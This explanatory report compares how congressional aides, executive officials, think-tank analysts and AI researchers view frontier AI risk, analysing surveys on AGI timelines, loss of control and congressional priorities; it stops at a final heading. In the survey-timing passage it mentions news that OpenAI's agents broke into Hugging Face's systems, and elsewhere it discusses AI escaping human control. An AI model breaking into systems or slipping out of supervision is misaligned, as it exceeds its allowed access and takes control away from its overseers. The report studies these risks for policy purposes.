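# Policy staff and frontier AI risk: how government and think-tank participants differ from researchers, and what that does to the rules

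## Who takes part: congressional aides, executive officials, think-tank analysts and researchers

Policy staff advise on, draft and negotiate public policy without holding elected office. In Washington they include congressional aides, executive branch officials and analysts at think tanks, which are organisations outside government that produce policy research and proposals. Since about 2023 some of them have worked on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and on the large-scale harm these models might do. Many of the technical claims about that harm come from researchers who build, test or study AI systems in companies, universities, institutes and nonprofits. Policy staff, who have different bosses, deadlines and rewards from researchers, normally handle such a claim before it becomes a bill, a presidential order or an agency rule.

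A legislative assistant in the House of Representatives might cover a dozen subjects, among them veterans, energy, trade and telecommunications. Suppose her chief of staff tells her on Monday that the member heard a talk over the weekend and wants to do something on AI. She has no training in computing, a hearing on Wednesday to prepare for, and perhaps one free afternoon to find a bill to co-sponsor, a letter to sign or a question to put to a witness. Real aides have described much the same position. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, describes 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus held with congressional staff in mid-2023 while working for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Aides repeatedly told Orpheus that AI was important but that they had had no time to learn about it. Only about one office in ten was thinking of leading on a bill or taking a central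 part in someone else's.

Researchers who worry about frontier models are mostly concerned with misuse and loss of control, rather than the deepfakes, jobs or electricity prices that "something on AI" might mean. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for hostile ends, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a weapon. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Unlike misuse, it may involve no culprit to deter or arrest.

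Catastrophic risk refers to the size of the harm, whatever its cause, but people set the threshold very differently. California's 2025 frontier AI law sets it at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The tournament's threshold is roughly ten million times higher in lives, so a probability of "catastrophe" means little without the definition used.

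### Congressional offices and committees

Each member of Congress runs a personal office and decides its pay, titles and division of work. *Congressional Staff* (2025), a study by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, uses 1,377 job advertisements to describe the usual posts. A legislative assistant covers one to nine issues, drafts bills and amendments, writes memos and floor statements, answers constituents' letters and meets advocacy groups. Offices commonly ask for two years or less of experience in Congress. The legislative director leads the legislative team, briefs the member on all policy, and in the House often covers some issues too. The chief of staff is the member's most senior adviser and controls hiring and, in the House, the budget.

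Job advertisements may understate the workload. Thomas and Clein, who analysed interviews with 74 congressional staffers for the directory company Leadership Connect, quote a former legislative director who had 28 issue areas at once. Nobody can know 28 subjects well, so the director's expertise is in how legislation moves: which bill already headed for a vote could carry an amendment, which committee aide to call, and whose support to line up first. In the invented case, the assistant would learn what she could about AI, the director would judge whether any proposal could advance, and the chief of staff would weigh whether it deserved the member's time and public support.

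Any member can introduce a bill, but most bills go no further than the committee that receives them. The committee's chair decides which bills get a hearing and a vote. The chair's aides usually prepare the text that the committee will amend, and bargain over it with the aides of the senior minority member. Committee aides cover fewer subjects than aides in members' personal offices and have no constituent mail to answer. They generally have more influence on the wording that becomes law, although there are far fewer of them. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted 1,170 House committee staff against 6,680 in members' own offices. The number of committee staff had fallen by 38 per cent since 1977, while the number in members' offices had barely changed.

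Neither chamber of Congress has a central technology committee, as Kornberg and Whitehead (2026) point out in *Eight Solutions to Unstick Congress*, so AI bills go to separate committees responsible for commerce, science, the courts or defence. They add that a few party leaders now write many bills themselves and rush them to a vote, often bypassing the committees. A committee aide's advantage is therefore greater on a bill that takes the ordinary path than on a package that the leadership assembles at the last minute.

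The staff is small and young. House rules cap a personal office at 18 permanent employees. Petersen found an average of 15, with only about eight in Washington. He counted 9,247 House staff in the chamber's telephone directory, while LegiStorm's *Congress By the Numbers* (2024) lists 11,309 from the company's own database. LegiStorm put their average age at 32, partly by estimating from graduation dates. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) gives an average of 27 across 12,000 aides in both chambers but doesn't explain its method, so LegiStorm's figure is safer. Either average would include chiefs of staff, so the typical legislative assistant is probably younger.

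Pay rises steeply with rank, and committees pay more than Member offices. The medians below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member and Committee Offices, 2024* (2025).

| Post in the House | Setting | Median pay for 2024, in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative correspondent | Personal office | $66,866 |
| Legislative assistant | Personal office | $78,605 |
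| Legislative director | Personal office | $120,715 |
| Chief of staff | Personal office | $192,456 |
| Professional staff member | Committee | $120,873 |
| Counsel | Committee | $147,428 |
| Staff director | Committee | $216,522 |

The House also has a pay floor of $45,000. Michael Beckel of the transparency group Issue One told Roll Call that aides still have huge financial incentives to leave for the private sector, and that lobbyists gain influence when a member's office has less institutional knowledge (*Can knowledge be power?*, 2026).

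Many House aides leave their jobs. Hetrick (2023), in *Despite improvement, last year's staff turnover was still among the House's worst*, reported that House turnover was 55 per cent higher in 2021 than in 2020. Retention improved in 2022, after the House raised office budgets by 21 per cent, but turnover was still the second worst since at least 2001. In 2025, Republican House offices had nearly 75 per cent more turnover than Democratic ones, according to LegiStorm. More offices will soon close because 56 House members were stepping down as of April 2026, the highest number in over three decades according to Brookings (2026).

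The House also has fewer permanent junior staff. Awan, a former director of strategy in the House's administrative office, reports in *When Interns Become Infrastructure* that it had 1,883 staff assistants, legislative correspondents and aides in 2016 and 1,574 in 2025, while interns and other temporary staff grew to about 19 per cent of the workforce. Awan also found that only 13 per cent of interns since 2009 had stayed or come back. Departing aides tend to take their knowledge with them. Thomas and Clein found that offices rarely have a formal way to record which outside experts proved useful or why an earlier bill failed, so a researcher who has spent a year explaining model testing to one aide may have to start again with the next.

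### The executive branch

Executive branch officials tend to cover narrower subjects than congressional aides and to have more colleagues who are specialists. They answer, directly or indirectly, to the president. Political appointees set the direction and normally leave with the president who chose them, while career civil servants continue the work from one administration to the next.

Two White House offices deal with AI regularly. The Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president and helps write national strategies. The National Security Council staff coordinate the departments on matters such as advanced chips, cyberattacks and weapons, and try to settle disagreements before they reach the president. Both offices borrow many of their people from other agencies for a year or two. They have power because they coordinate the departments and have access to the president,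 but they generally need a department with legal authority to bind a company.

For AI, that department is often Commerce. Its Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies a company may send abroad and to whom. The bureau can refuse a licence for a shipment of chips and penalise a firm that ships without one. Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI tests models, often under agreements with their developers, helps develop standards and guidance, and serves as a point of contact for industry. It has no power to license a model or stop its release.

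### Think tanks, and how people change jobs

Think-tank analysts have no formal power in either branch. They write short papers for Congress, testify, comment on drafts and suggest bill language, which saves an aide days of work. They also respond to the executive branch's public requests for comment, brief its officials and write plans that a new administration may take up.

Much of this work follows party lines. For a 2023 report on expertise in Congress, the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, interviewed Kevin Kosar, who had moved from the Congressional Research Service to the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank. He said that an employee at the research service had "no skin in the game", while people on the right came to him at the institute because they knew where it stood and wanted to work out ideas within their own worldview. The Brennan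 Center also cited a study in which even the most ideological aides trusted Congress's support agencies twice as much as outside sources that shared their politics. An analyst who shares an aide's politics therefore gets access more easily but is not necessarily believed.

Moves like Kosar's are common. Dean Ball went from a research post at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, to the White House science office in 2025, and within months to another think tank. Paul Christiano, a technical researcher who had worked at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Fellowships such as TechCongress place technologists in congressional offices, and some former committee aides become lobbyists who deal with their successors. Because people move around this much, "researcher" and "official" are better read as names for jobs than for fixed camps. People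 who change jobs also change bosses, and their work is then judged by different standards.

### Three routes to a rule

A statute starts with an idea in a member's office or a committee. Aides describe what they want, and lawyers in the House or Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel turn it into statutory language. Both chambers must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto. Opponents can stop a bill at many points. A committee chair can leave it off the agenda, House leaders can keep it from a floor vote, and 41 senators can usually prevent a final vote in the Senate. A statute is hard to undo because repeal requires the same process.

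An executive order needs far fewer people. White House staff write the draft, departments comment, Justice Department lawyers check its legality and the president signs it, without a vote in Congress. The order directs federal agencies, and it can reach private companies only through powers the president already has under the Constitution or an existing statute. Courts can strike it down and Congress can refuse to fund it, but the most common threat is that the next president will revoke it. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order, issued in October 2023.

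An agency regulation has the force of law if Congress has given the agency authority over the subject. The agency's staff and lawyers write it. They usually publish a proposal, take public comments, answer the main objections and issue a final rule. The White House budget office reviews important rules during this process and can delay them. Companies can then sue, and their chances have improved since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Kornberg and Whitehead fault Congress for not responding with more specific statutes. The ruling makes it riskier for officials to stretch an old law to cover a new technology such as AI.

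Congress exempted export controls from the comment requirement and from most ordinary court review, so the Bureau of Industry and Security can put a rule on chips into effect almost at once. The main obstacles are inside the government, where the departments of State, Defense and Energy have a say and the White House can make the final decision.

### What each group gets rewarded for

An aide succeeds by serving one member. A former correspondent told Thomas and Clein that everything flows from the member's goals, and their interviewees credited promotion to visible initiative more often than to time served. Several also mentioned writing that sounded unmistakably like the boss. This evidence comes from a careers guide and overrepresents people who did well, but job advertisements support the same conclusion. House offices hiring a legislative director ask for proven success in advancing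 policy initiatives.

It is less clear how much credit an aide gets when a bill becomes law. Roll Call (2022) quoted a Senate legislative director who thought the incentives to collaborate were weaker than at any point in their career. Members also introduce many bills they don't expect to pass, to take a position or please a constituency, and an aide can benefit from those too. A researcher may therefore quickly find a sponsor for an idea that never becomes law.

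Officials get credit for carrying out the president's policy, including when it reverses last year's. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a broad rule on AI chip exports in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and announced in May that it would rescind the rule. An official may argue against such a change in a meeting, but once the decision is made, the official's job is to write a version that works and will hold up legally.

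Analysts need government readers and funding. A paper that shapes a bill helps with the next grant, so analysts have reason to favour proposals that an office could adopt this session and topics that funders already care about. The conclusion that nobody knows enough to act yet, even if sound, is less useful to an aide who has a bill to write.

Researchers build reputations on results that are new and that hold up when others check them. Company researchers also work for an employer with products to sell, and may not be free to publish everything they find. The habits that protect a researcher, such as stating a range, listing the test conditions and declining to go beyond the data, can leave an aide without much to use. She needs a specific number for the draft, and the committee counsel will ask her where it came from.

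## How security officials, policy analysts and AI researchers rate the risk

Recent surveys give mixed support to researchers' occasional complaint that policy people take frontier risk less seriously than they do. National security officials who work on AI expect human-level systems sooner than researchers in comparable surveys do, and many of them put high odds on losing control of such systems. Think-tank analysts forecast AI progress much as computer scientists do. But the officials gave lower odds of human extinction than AI researchers had given in 2023. All of these comparisons depend heavily on how the questions were worded and who agreed to answer them.

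### What security officials expect

The fullest evidence on officials comes from a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 practitioners, who responded between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked respondents to suggest others, and offered $150 for a questionnaire that took 30 to 50 minutes. About 87 per cent of those who completed it were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors on the National Security Council staff.

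Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about "AGI-like" systems, which they defined as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median respondent expected such systems in 2032, with 63 per cent expecting them by that year and 80 per cent by 2035. The median date for superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly surpasses people in all domains, was 2038, although twenty respondents thought AI would never advance from AGI to superintelligence.

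Respondents also estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median was 33 per cent, and 87 per cent of respondents put it at 10 per cent or higher. Few answers were close to the median. The middle half ran from 15 to 75 per cent, with clusters towards both ends. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili telling the launch event that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Her own figures don't support that, since about half of the respondents put the chance at a third or less.

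It is also unclear what each respondent understood by "outside human control". The phrase could describe one agent that escapes supervision for an afternoon, or a permanent transfer of power from people to machines. Answers to two other questions suggest that many respondents were thinking of something much less severe than a disaster. Only 26 per cent gave a probability of 10 per cent or more to an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050, and most of the rest chose the 1 to 5 per cent range or a lower one. A majority put the chance of AI-driven extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent. Several written comments described a gradual loss of control, in which offices hand work to AI, lose the skills to do it themselves and no longer know what they have handed over.

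### The risk they would accept

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then asked respondents what chance of catastrophe they would tolerate for the wealth and strategic advantage that AI leadership could bring. About 35 per cent set the limit below 1 per cent, while 26 per cent would accept 5 per cent or higher. Another 24 per cent were too uncertain to name a figure.

Only 56 people gave concrete answers for both this limit and their own estimate of the risk. About 25 of them (45 per cent) put the probability of catastrophe in a higher range than the one they would accept, and about nine (16 per cent) chose the same range for both. The report's summary combines these two groups into the 61 per cent who rate the risk at or above the level they find acceptable.

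That is about 34 people out of 111. The foreword, by the institute's chief executive and a retired air force general, wrongly calls them a majority of respondents. Fewer than half of the 56 placed the risk above their own limit, and the question concerned the years up to 2050, yet a later passage states that most experts believe the risk already exceeds their limit. Someone who chose the same range for the risk and the limit may believe that the risk is slightly below the limit. The result shows that a good number of people with long government careers think the country is running a risk it shouldn't, but not how common that view is among officials, or even among the respondents who skipped a question or answered "unsure".

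Respondents gave high estimates of risk but were divided over whether to slow AI development. Asked to weigh speed against safety, 38 per cent wanted a balance, 32 per cent leaned towards safety and 29 per cent leaned towards speed. In their written comments, some put winning the competition with other countries first, while others would have moved resources into arms control even if the United States lost some capability as a result. An official who argues for faster deployment may believe in the danger but think that falling behind China is worse, though a researcher could reasonably take the argument as a sign that the official doesn't believe in it.

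### Misuse, control and biology

When respondents ranked the top three threats that AI poses to US national security, 72 per cent included adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second with 51 per cent. Security flaws in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI tied for third, with 39 per cent each.

Officials who rank misuse first may still take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. The median respondent put the chance of AI escaping human control at one in three. The ranking may also reflect the survey's design. The question was about threats to national security, a phrase that directs attention to adversaries, and every respondent saw the options in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top.

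The policies they favoured apply to both kinds of danger. Roughly three-quarters rated model testing and evaluation four or five out of five as a way to reduce catastrophic risk, the highest rating for any measure. Only 10 per cent wanted developers to prioritise systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the kind researchers most worry about losing control of.

Twenty-five respondents, mostly specialists in weapons of mass destruction, answered an optional set of questions on biological weapons. A third thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone will develop such a weapon, and another 37 per cent thought it would within two to three years. Twelve per cent thought it unlikely ever to do so. Fifty-two per cent expected AI to favour attackers over defenders, while 12 per cent expected the opposite.

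Respondents disagreed about how much design skill matters. Most accepted that AI can already design pathogens, but many argued that this is the easy part, and that an attacker must still grow the organism in a laboratory, store it and spread it effectively. There were so few respondents that each accounts for about four percentage points, so the exact figures mean little.

Mauro quotes Melissa Hopkins, an adviser at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who gave the figures as 70 per cent for "already" and 33 per cent for "within two to three years", although the 70 per cent is the total for both answers. Hopkins also found more agreement about the risk in the survey than in most of her conversations with people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. If her impression is right, security specialists are more worried about this risk than many of the scientists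 are. But nobody put the same questions to both groups, so the comparison rests on one adviser's impression.

### Policy analysts beside computer scientists

The Forecasting Research Institute has put the same questions to policy analysts and technical experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's panel, LEAP, which started in June 2025. Members receive five or six forecasting questions about once a month, with precise rules for deciding who was right. They explain their forecasts in writing, and the institute pays them to take part and awards prizes for accuracy. The experts in the first three rounds were 119 people from policy organisations and think tanks, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists.

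The institute's summary states that these groups differ little, and the underlying comparison mostly supports this. Murphy and colleagues used 14 questions on which a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Panellists gave several dates and ranges for many of these questions, which produced 68 forecasts in all. The four groups form six pairs, so there were 408 comparisons. The difference was statistically significant in 32 of them, or 7.8 per cent. Chance alone would produce about 20 at the threshold Murphy and colleagues used.

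Individual panellists disagreed much more than the groups did. Asked what share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI, a quarter of the experts gave a central forecast of 50 per cent or more, while another quarter gave 10 per cent or less. Across all the questions where the variation could be broken down, about half of it came from disagreement between individuals and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. Working at a think tank is therefore a weak predictor of a panellist's forecasts.

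Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that moderate differences can go undetected in groups of this size. A more basic limit is that none of the 14 questions asked for the chance of a catastrophe. They covered matters such as electricity use, self-driving taxis, AI help at work and the size of AI's effect on society. Two people can agree with the median expert forecast that AI will assist with 18 per cent of US working hours by 2030 and disagree completely about whether it could kill millions. So LEAP is good evidence that policy analysts who follow AI expect about the same pace of change as computer scientists, but only indirect evidence that they see the same danger.

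### The question about vote shares

For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would, at that date, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 per cent. This is a predicted share of the panel, but people often cite it as the experts' probability of rapid progress, which is also how the institute first reported it.

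In a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, a reader objected that these were not probabilities. A predicted share of votes can be very different from the chance of an event. Suppose one panellist is sure that progress will be moderate and that 23 per cent of her colleagues will call it rapid anyway. She answers 23 while giving rapid progress no chance. Another thinks there is a 23 per cent chance of progress so fast that everyone will vote for the rapid scenario, and that otherwise nobody will. He may also answer 23, because that is the average share he expects.

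The institute chose this format because nobody can measure "rapid progress" directly. It planned to settle the question by a vote of the panel in 2030, so that it could score forecasts against the result and reward accurate ones. After the criticism, it corrected the report in December 2025 to say that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

Critics also pointed out that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and panellists who expected less had no lower option to choose. Neither problem affects the comparison between groups much, since the scenario question was only one of the 14. But the 23 per cent figure can't serve as the experts' estimate of how likely very fast progress is.

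### How wording moves the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a LEAP round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The security survey opened before that round closed, and this brief overlap makes the difference between their AGI dates easier to interpret. The best-known figures for published AI researchers come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and treats AI risk as a priority, summarises those answers.

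| Who answered | When | What had to arrive | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security practitioners (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | April to July 2026 | AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 2032 |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April to May 2026 | AI that most panellists agree is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
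| Published AI researchers (80,000 Hours) | Late 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |

Judging by these dates, the security practitioners seem far more impressed by AI than the experts are. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say their respondents' dates are close to those of professional forecasters, citing the forecasting site Metaculus and the AI Futures Project. But the dates aren't close to those of LEAP's superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, whose median was 2047.

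The definitions alone could account for much of the difference, though some of it may be real. Under LEAP's definition, AI must beat a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so one profession that is hard to automate can delay AGI for years. Most of the panel must also agree that AGI has arrived. The security survey let each respondent decide what counted as human-level intelligence, so the same person could consistently answer 2032 there and 2045 in LEAP.

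An experiment inside the 2023 survey shows how large such an effect can be. The organisers asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the answers should have been similar, but the median was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Both groups came from the same pool of researchers and answered in the same weeks, so the 69-year gap comes from the wording. The 18-year gap between the security practitioners and LEAP's experts looks unremarkable by comparison.

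Estimates of small probabilities are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered with a percentage. When the institute asked for odds of one in some number, and gave examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median was one in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

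Most of the security respondents put the chance of AI-driven extinction below 1 per cent, while the median researcher in the 2023 survey gave 5 per cent. Officials may well be less worried about extinction than researchers, but these two figures can't establish it, because the questions differed. The researchers' question covered extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so it included futures in which people survive but lose control for good. It also didn't have the 50-year limit that the officials' question had. And the researchers wrote down their own number, while the officials picked from a list of ranges that included "below 1 per cent", which makes such an answer seem reasonable.

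### How quickly the answers age

The median date AI researchers predicted for machines that can do every task fell from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the two. If researchers' forecasts can move by 13 years in one year, a comparison of their answers from 2023 with officials' answers from 2026 partly measures what happened to AI in the meantime. The newest survey of researchers by AI Impacts, which also ran the earlier two, has the same problem. It came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024, sixteen months before the security survey opened.

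AI researchers have also tended to forecast milestones later than they arrived, according to 80,000 Hours. Recent benchmark results suggest that the median LEAP expert substantially underestimates progress too, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026). Comparing officials with older expert surveys is therefore likely to make the officials look more alarmed than the experts, even if both groups would give similar answers today.

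The security survey is also dated. Tkeshelashvili said at the launch event that the survey opened just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong cyber skills, and closed just before the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Several respondents wrote that they had shortened their forecasts over the previous few months. The survey does not show how respondents would have answered in August.

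### Who answered, and who didn't

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say the security survey's sample probably overrepresents people who see AI as an important policy issue. More than 93 per cent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 per cent dealt with AI risks and opportunities in their current jobs. An official who thinks the subject is overblown would probably not spend 40 minutes on such a questionnaire.

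The think tank ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and hosts a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. The think tank says its authors alone are responsible for the analysis, and the report includes several results that don't help a campaign, such as the low extinction estimates. The partnership could still have affected which questions the survey included and who wanted to answer them.

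LEAP has a more systematic sample. Murphy and colleagues drew up lists of prominent people in each field and compared those who joined with those they had invited. Even so, only about 11 per cent of the people approached as policy experts took part, and about 3.5 per cent of those approached in industry. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 18 per cent of those invited but 8 per cent of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, on a deliberately broad definition, made up 14 per cent of those invited but 28 per cent of respondents. That movement has funded and staffed much of the work on catastrophic AI risk.

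Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving some respondents less weight, and the overall forecasts hardly changed, which is reassuring about the medians. But they statistically tested for group differences using the uncorrected answers, so the correction doesn't apply to their finding that policy analysts and computer scientists agree.

LEAP's definition of "policy" matters even more. Its 119 policy experts include staff of Brookings and RAND, but also of Epoch AI, which measures computing power and tests models, and of GovAI, an AI governance research institute. Many people at Epoch AI do technical research. LEAP's comparison of policy experts with computer scientists is therefore partly a comparison between researchers, so agreement between the two groups is less surprising than it sounds.

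The two surveys aren't fully independent either. Two of the security report's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which also advised on the questions, and LEAP's policy group includes staff of the Future of Life Institute. If the surveys drew on the same networks, they may agree because they reached similar people.

The 2023 survey has a different weakness, which is that few of its respondents specialise in catastrophic risk. They had published in leading AI venues, and most of them work on making systems perform better. The researchers who visit congressional offices to warn about loss of control are a small and unusually worried part of the profession. Someone who complains that policy people don't take the risk seriously is probably comparing those researchers with ordinary officials and aides. The surveys make nearly the opposite comparison, between policy people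 who already specialise in AI and researchers who mostly don't specialise in its dangers.

Some testimony about officials in general supports the complaint. In their written answers, the security respondents agreed almost unanimously that the national security sector underestimates the pace of AI and adapts too slowly. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Several described colleagues who were only now starting conversations that specialists had had years earlier. The respondents are specialists describing people who had no chance to reply, and specialists in any field tend to think that others neglect it. Still, many of them have observed the institutions from inside for a decade or more.

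There is less evidence about Congress. Of the security respondents with government experience, 17 per cent, or about 16 people, had worked in or for Congress. That figure combines former members, their staff and employees of support agencies such as the Congressional Research Service, and a security think tank or its contacts chose whom to invite. LEAP has no separate group for congressional staff. A House legislative assistant who covers AI as one of a dozen subjects would have had little chance of being invited to either survey.

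## What legislators, their aides and state officials put first

People can believe a risk is real and still put other work first. An aide might think AI systems could escape human control but work on a deepfake bill because her boss sits on the committee that will take it up and a parent in the district has complained. The surveys of security officials and forecasters mostly measured belief. The evidence on Congress and the states is thinner and mostly concerns priorities. It consists of a few staff polls, two attempts to catalogue what members say in public, a survey of local officials and a set of state reports.

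### Polls of congressional aides

CNCT Capitol Pulse, which polls congressional staff, asked them who should regulate AI. According to HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*, 57 per cent of those who answered wanted a combination of federal and state rules, and 37 per cent wanted federal rules only. State rules alone and presidential executive orders were each chosen by 3 per cent. Republican and Democratic aides supported the combination at almost the same rate.

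HillFaith, a news site and Christian ministry for congressional staff, published the figures in early 2026 without a sample size, fieldwork dates or an explanation of how Capitol Pulse found its respondents. The Institute for Family Studies added none of these details when it repeated the results. The missing sample size matters most for small groups. HillFaith highlights the 77 per cent of Republican women who favoured a mix, but that could be 10 women out of 13 or 100 out of 130. Both write-ups also call the winning option a "reasonable" combination, and if the aides saw that word, it probably led some of them to choose it.

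The results of a second Capitol Pulse question give more reason for caution. HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* reports that 86 per cent of aides prefer government to private industry as the regulator. HillFaith says this is the average of 77 per cent among Republican aides and 96 per cent among Democratic ones, which gives the parties equal weight however many people in each replied. It also reports 88 per cent for aides over 30 and 94 per cent for younger ones, and the overall figure should fall between those two. One possible explanation for the discrepancy is that more Democrats than Republicans answered.

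Polls of congressional staff are weak evidence even when the organisers disclose everything. For LegBranch's *Congressional Capacity Survey*, researchers sent questionnaires to 8,485 people in 2017 and got 441 responses. The Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress 2024* (2024) is based on 138 replies from more than 2,700 senior staffers contacted. About 5% of those contacted replied to each survey, and nobody knows whether the rest hold the same views.

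Neither published Capitol Pulse question covered what the rules should prevent, how likely aides think serious harm is, or how important AI is compared with their other work. An aide who thinks AI is harmless but dislikes federal power could choose the same answer as one who fears losing control of AI.

Two other polls come closer to measuring priorities, and together they show that wanting Congress to regulate AI can be far more common than expecting it to. The consultancy Penta surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers, senior staff and what it calls key opinion formers between February and April 2026. In Penta's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026), 51 per cent put AI among the three areas most in need of more federal regulation, ahead of cryptocurrency (34 per cent) and healthcare costs (27 per cent). But Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a poll of senior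 congressional staff taken in April, found that only 11 per cent thought a federal AI framework likely to pass in the current Congress, compared with 43 per cent for a law to protect children online and 48 per cent for the Farm Bill.

An aide may badly want a law that she expects to fail, so her expectations don't necessarily reflect her preferences. But aides have little time, and many will spend it on bills that could pass. Penta's figure has a different limitation, since "artificial intelligence" was a single item on its list. A respondent who chose it might have been thinking of chatbots, electricity bills or biological weapons.

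Legislators also have to divide their time between AI and other issues. When members of Congress returned in April 2026, they faced the Iran war, government funding and a calendar shortened by the midterm elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026).

### What members say in public

Members of Congress rarely fill in questionnaires, so two projects worked from their public record. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers all of Congress. It used one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for each member's statements on AI, and another, GPT-4o, to score the statements on three scales: how seriously the member takes AGI, how much they worry about a risk to humanity as a whole, and how far competition with China drives their views. The project cost about $300.

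The search found no substantial quotes from 151 members, and the author left them out of the charts. Of the others, the post names 21 who take AGI seriously, including ten Democrats, ten Republicans and one independent, Bernie Sanders. The author labels seven of the 21, six of them Republicans, as worried mainly about losing a race with China. Representative Nancy Mace, for example, said that if the United States fell behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat who also takes AGI seriously, talks more about lost jobs and AI's effect on the human spirit. These members take AGI seriously, as do the researchers who warn about frontier AI, but many of them have different priorities from those researchers.

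Three of the members most concerned with safety have some technical background. Bill Foster used neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer is studying for a master's in machine learning.

Anusha Mathur, an assistant editor at the news outlet NOTUS, collected statements and AI bills from as many members of Congress as she could, and sorted 256 members as generally critical of AI, generally positive or mixed. (Her party totals add up to 255.) She classed nearly 70 per cent of the Republicans as positive and nearly 60 per cent of the Democrats as critical. Fewer than 15 per cent of each party held the other party's majority view.

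The LessWrong post found no obvious party split over AGI, while Mathur found a wide one over AI. Both can be right because they measured different things. Mathur tended to count members who sponsored new safeguards as critical of AI and members who wanted deregulation as positive about it. Republicans and Democrats disagreed about regulating business long before ChatGPT, so some of the split comes from how she defined the categories. For example, a Republican who thinks AGI is five years away and wants fewer rules so that America builds it first would count as positive.

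Mathur's account of her own work also shows why public statements are weak evidence of belief. She emailed every member to ask whether their label was fair, anxious communications staff began to call, and she ended up with about a dozen fewer Democrats in the critical group. One of those she moved to "mixed" was Representative Dave Min, who had said at a roundtable that without action on AI the country might face a revolution. His reply to her email praised AI's "tremendous innovation" before it turned to safety and jobs. Min may well believe both statements, but neither shows which worry would decide his vote.

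A commenter on the LessWrong post, who had recently started working in politics, advised readers to compare what members say with how they vote, since a member can voice concern about a problem and then oppose every bill on it. Silence is just as hard to interpret, because some of the 151 may never have thought about AI, while others may be privately worried but see no benefit in sounding like science fiction. The post's author also calls the scores noisy and checked only some of them by hand.

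Statements are better evidence of priorities. They show what a member, or the member's press secretary, thinks worth telling voters.

### Local officials and state committees

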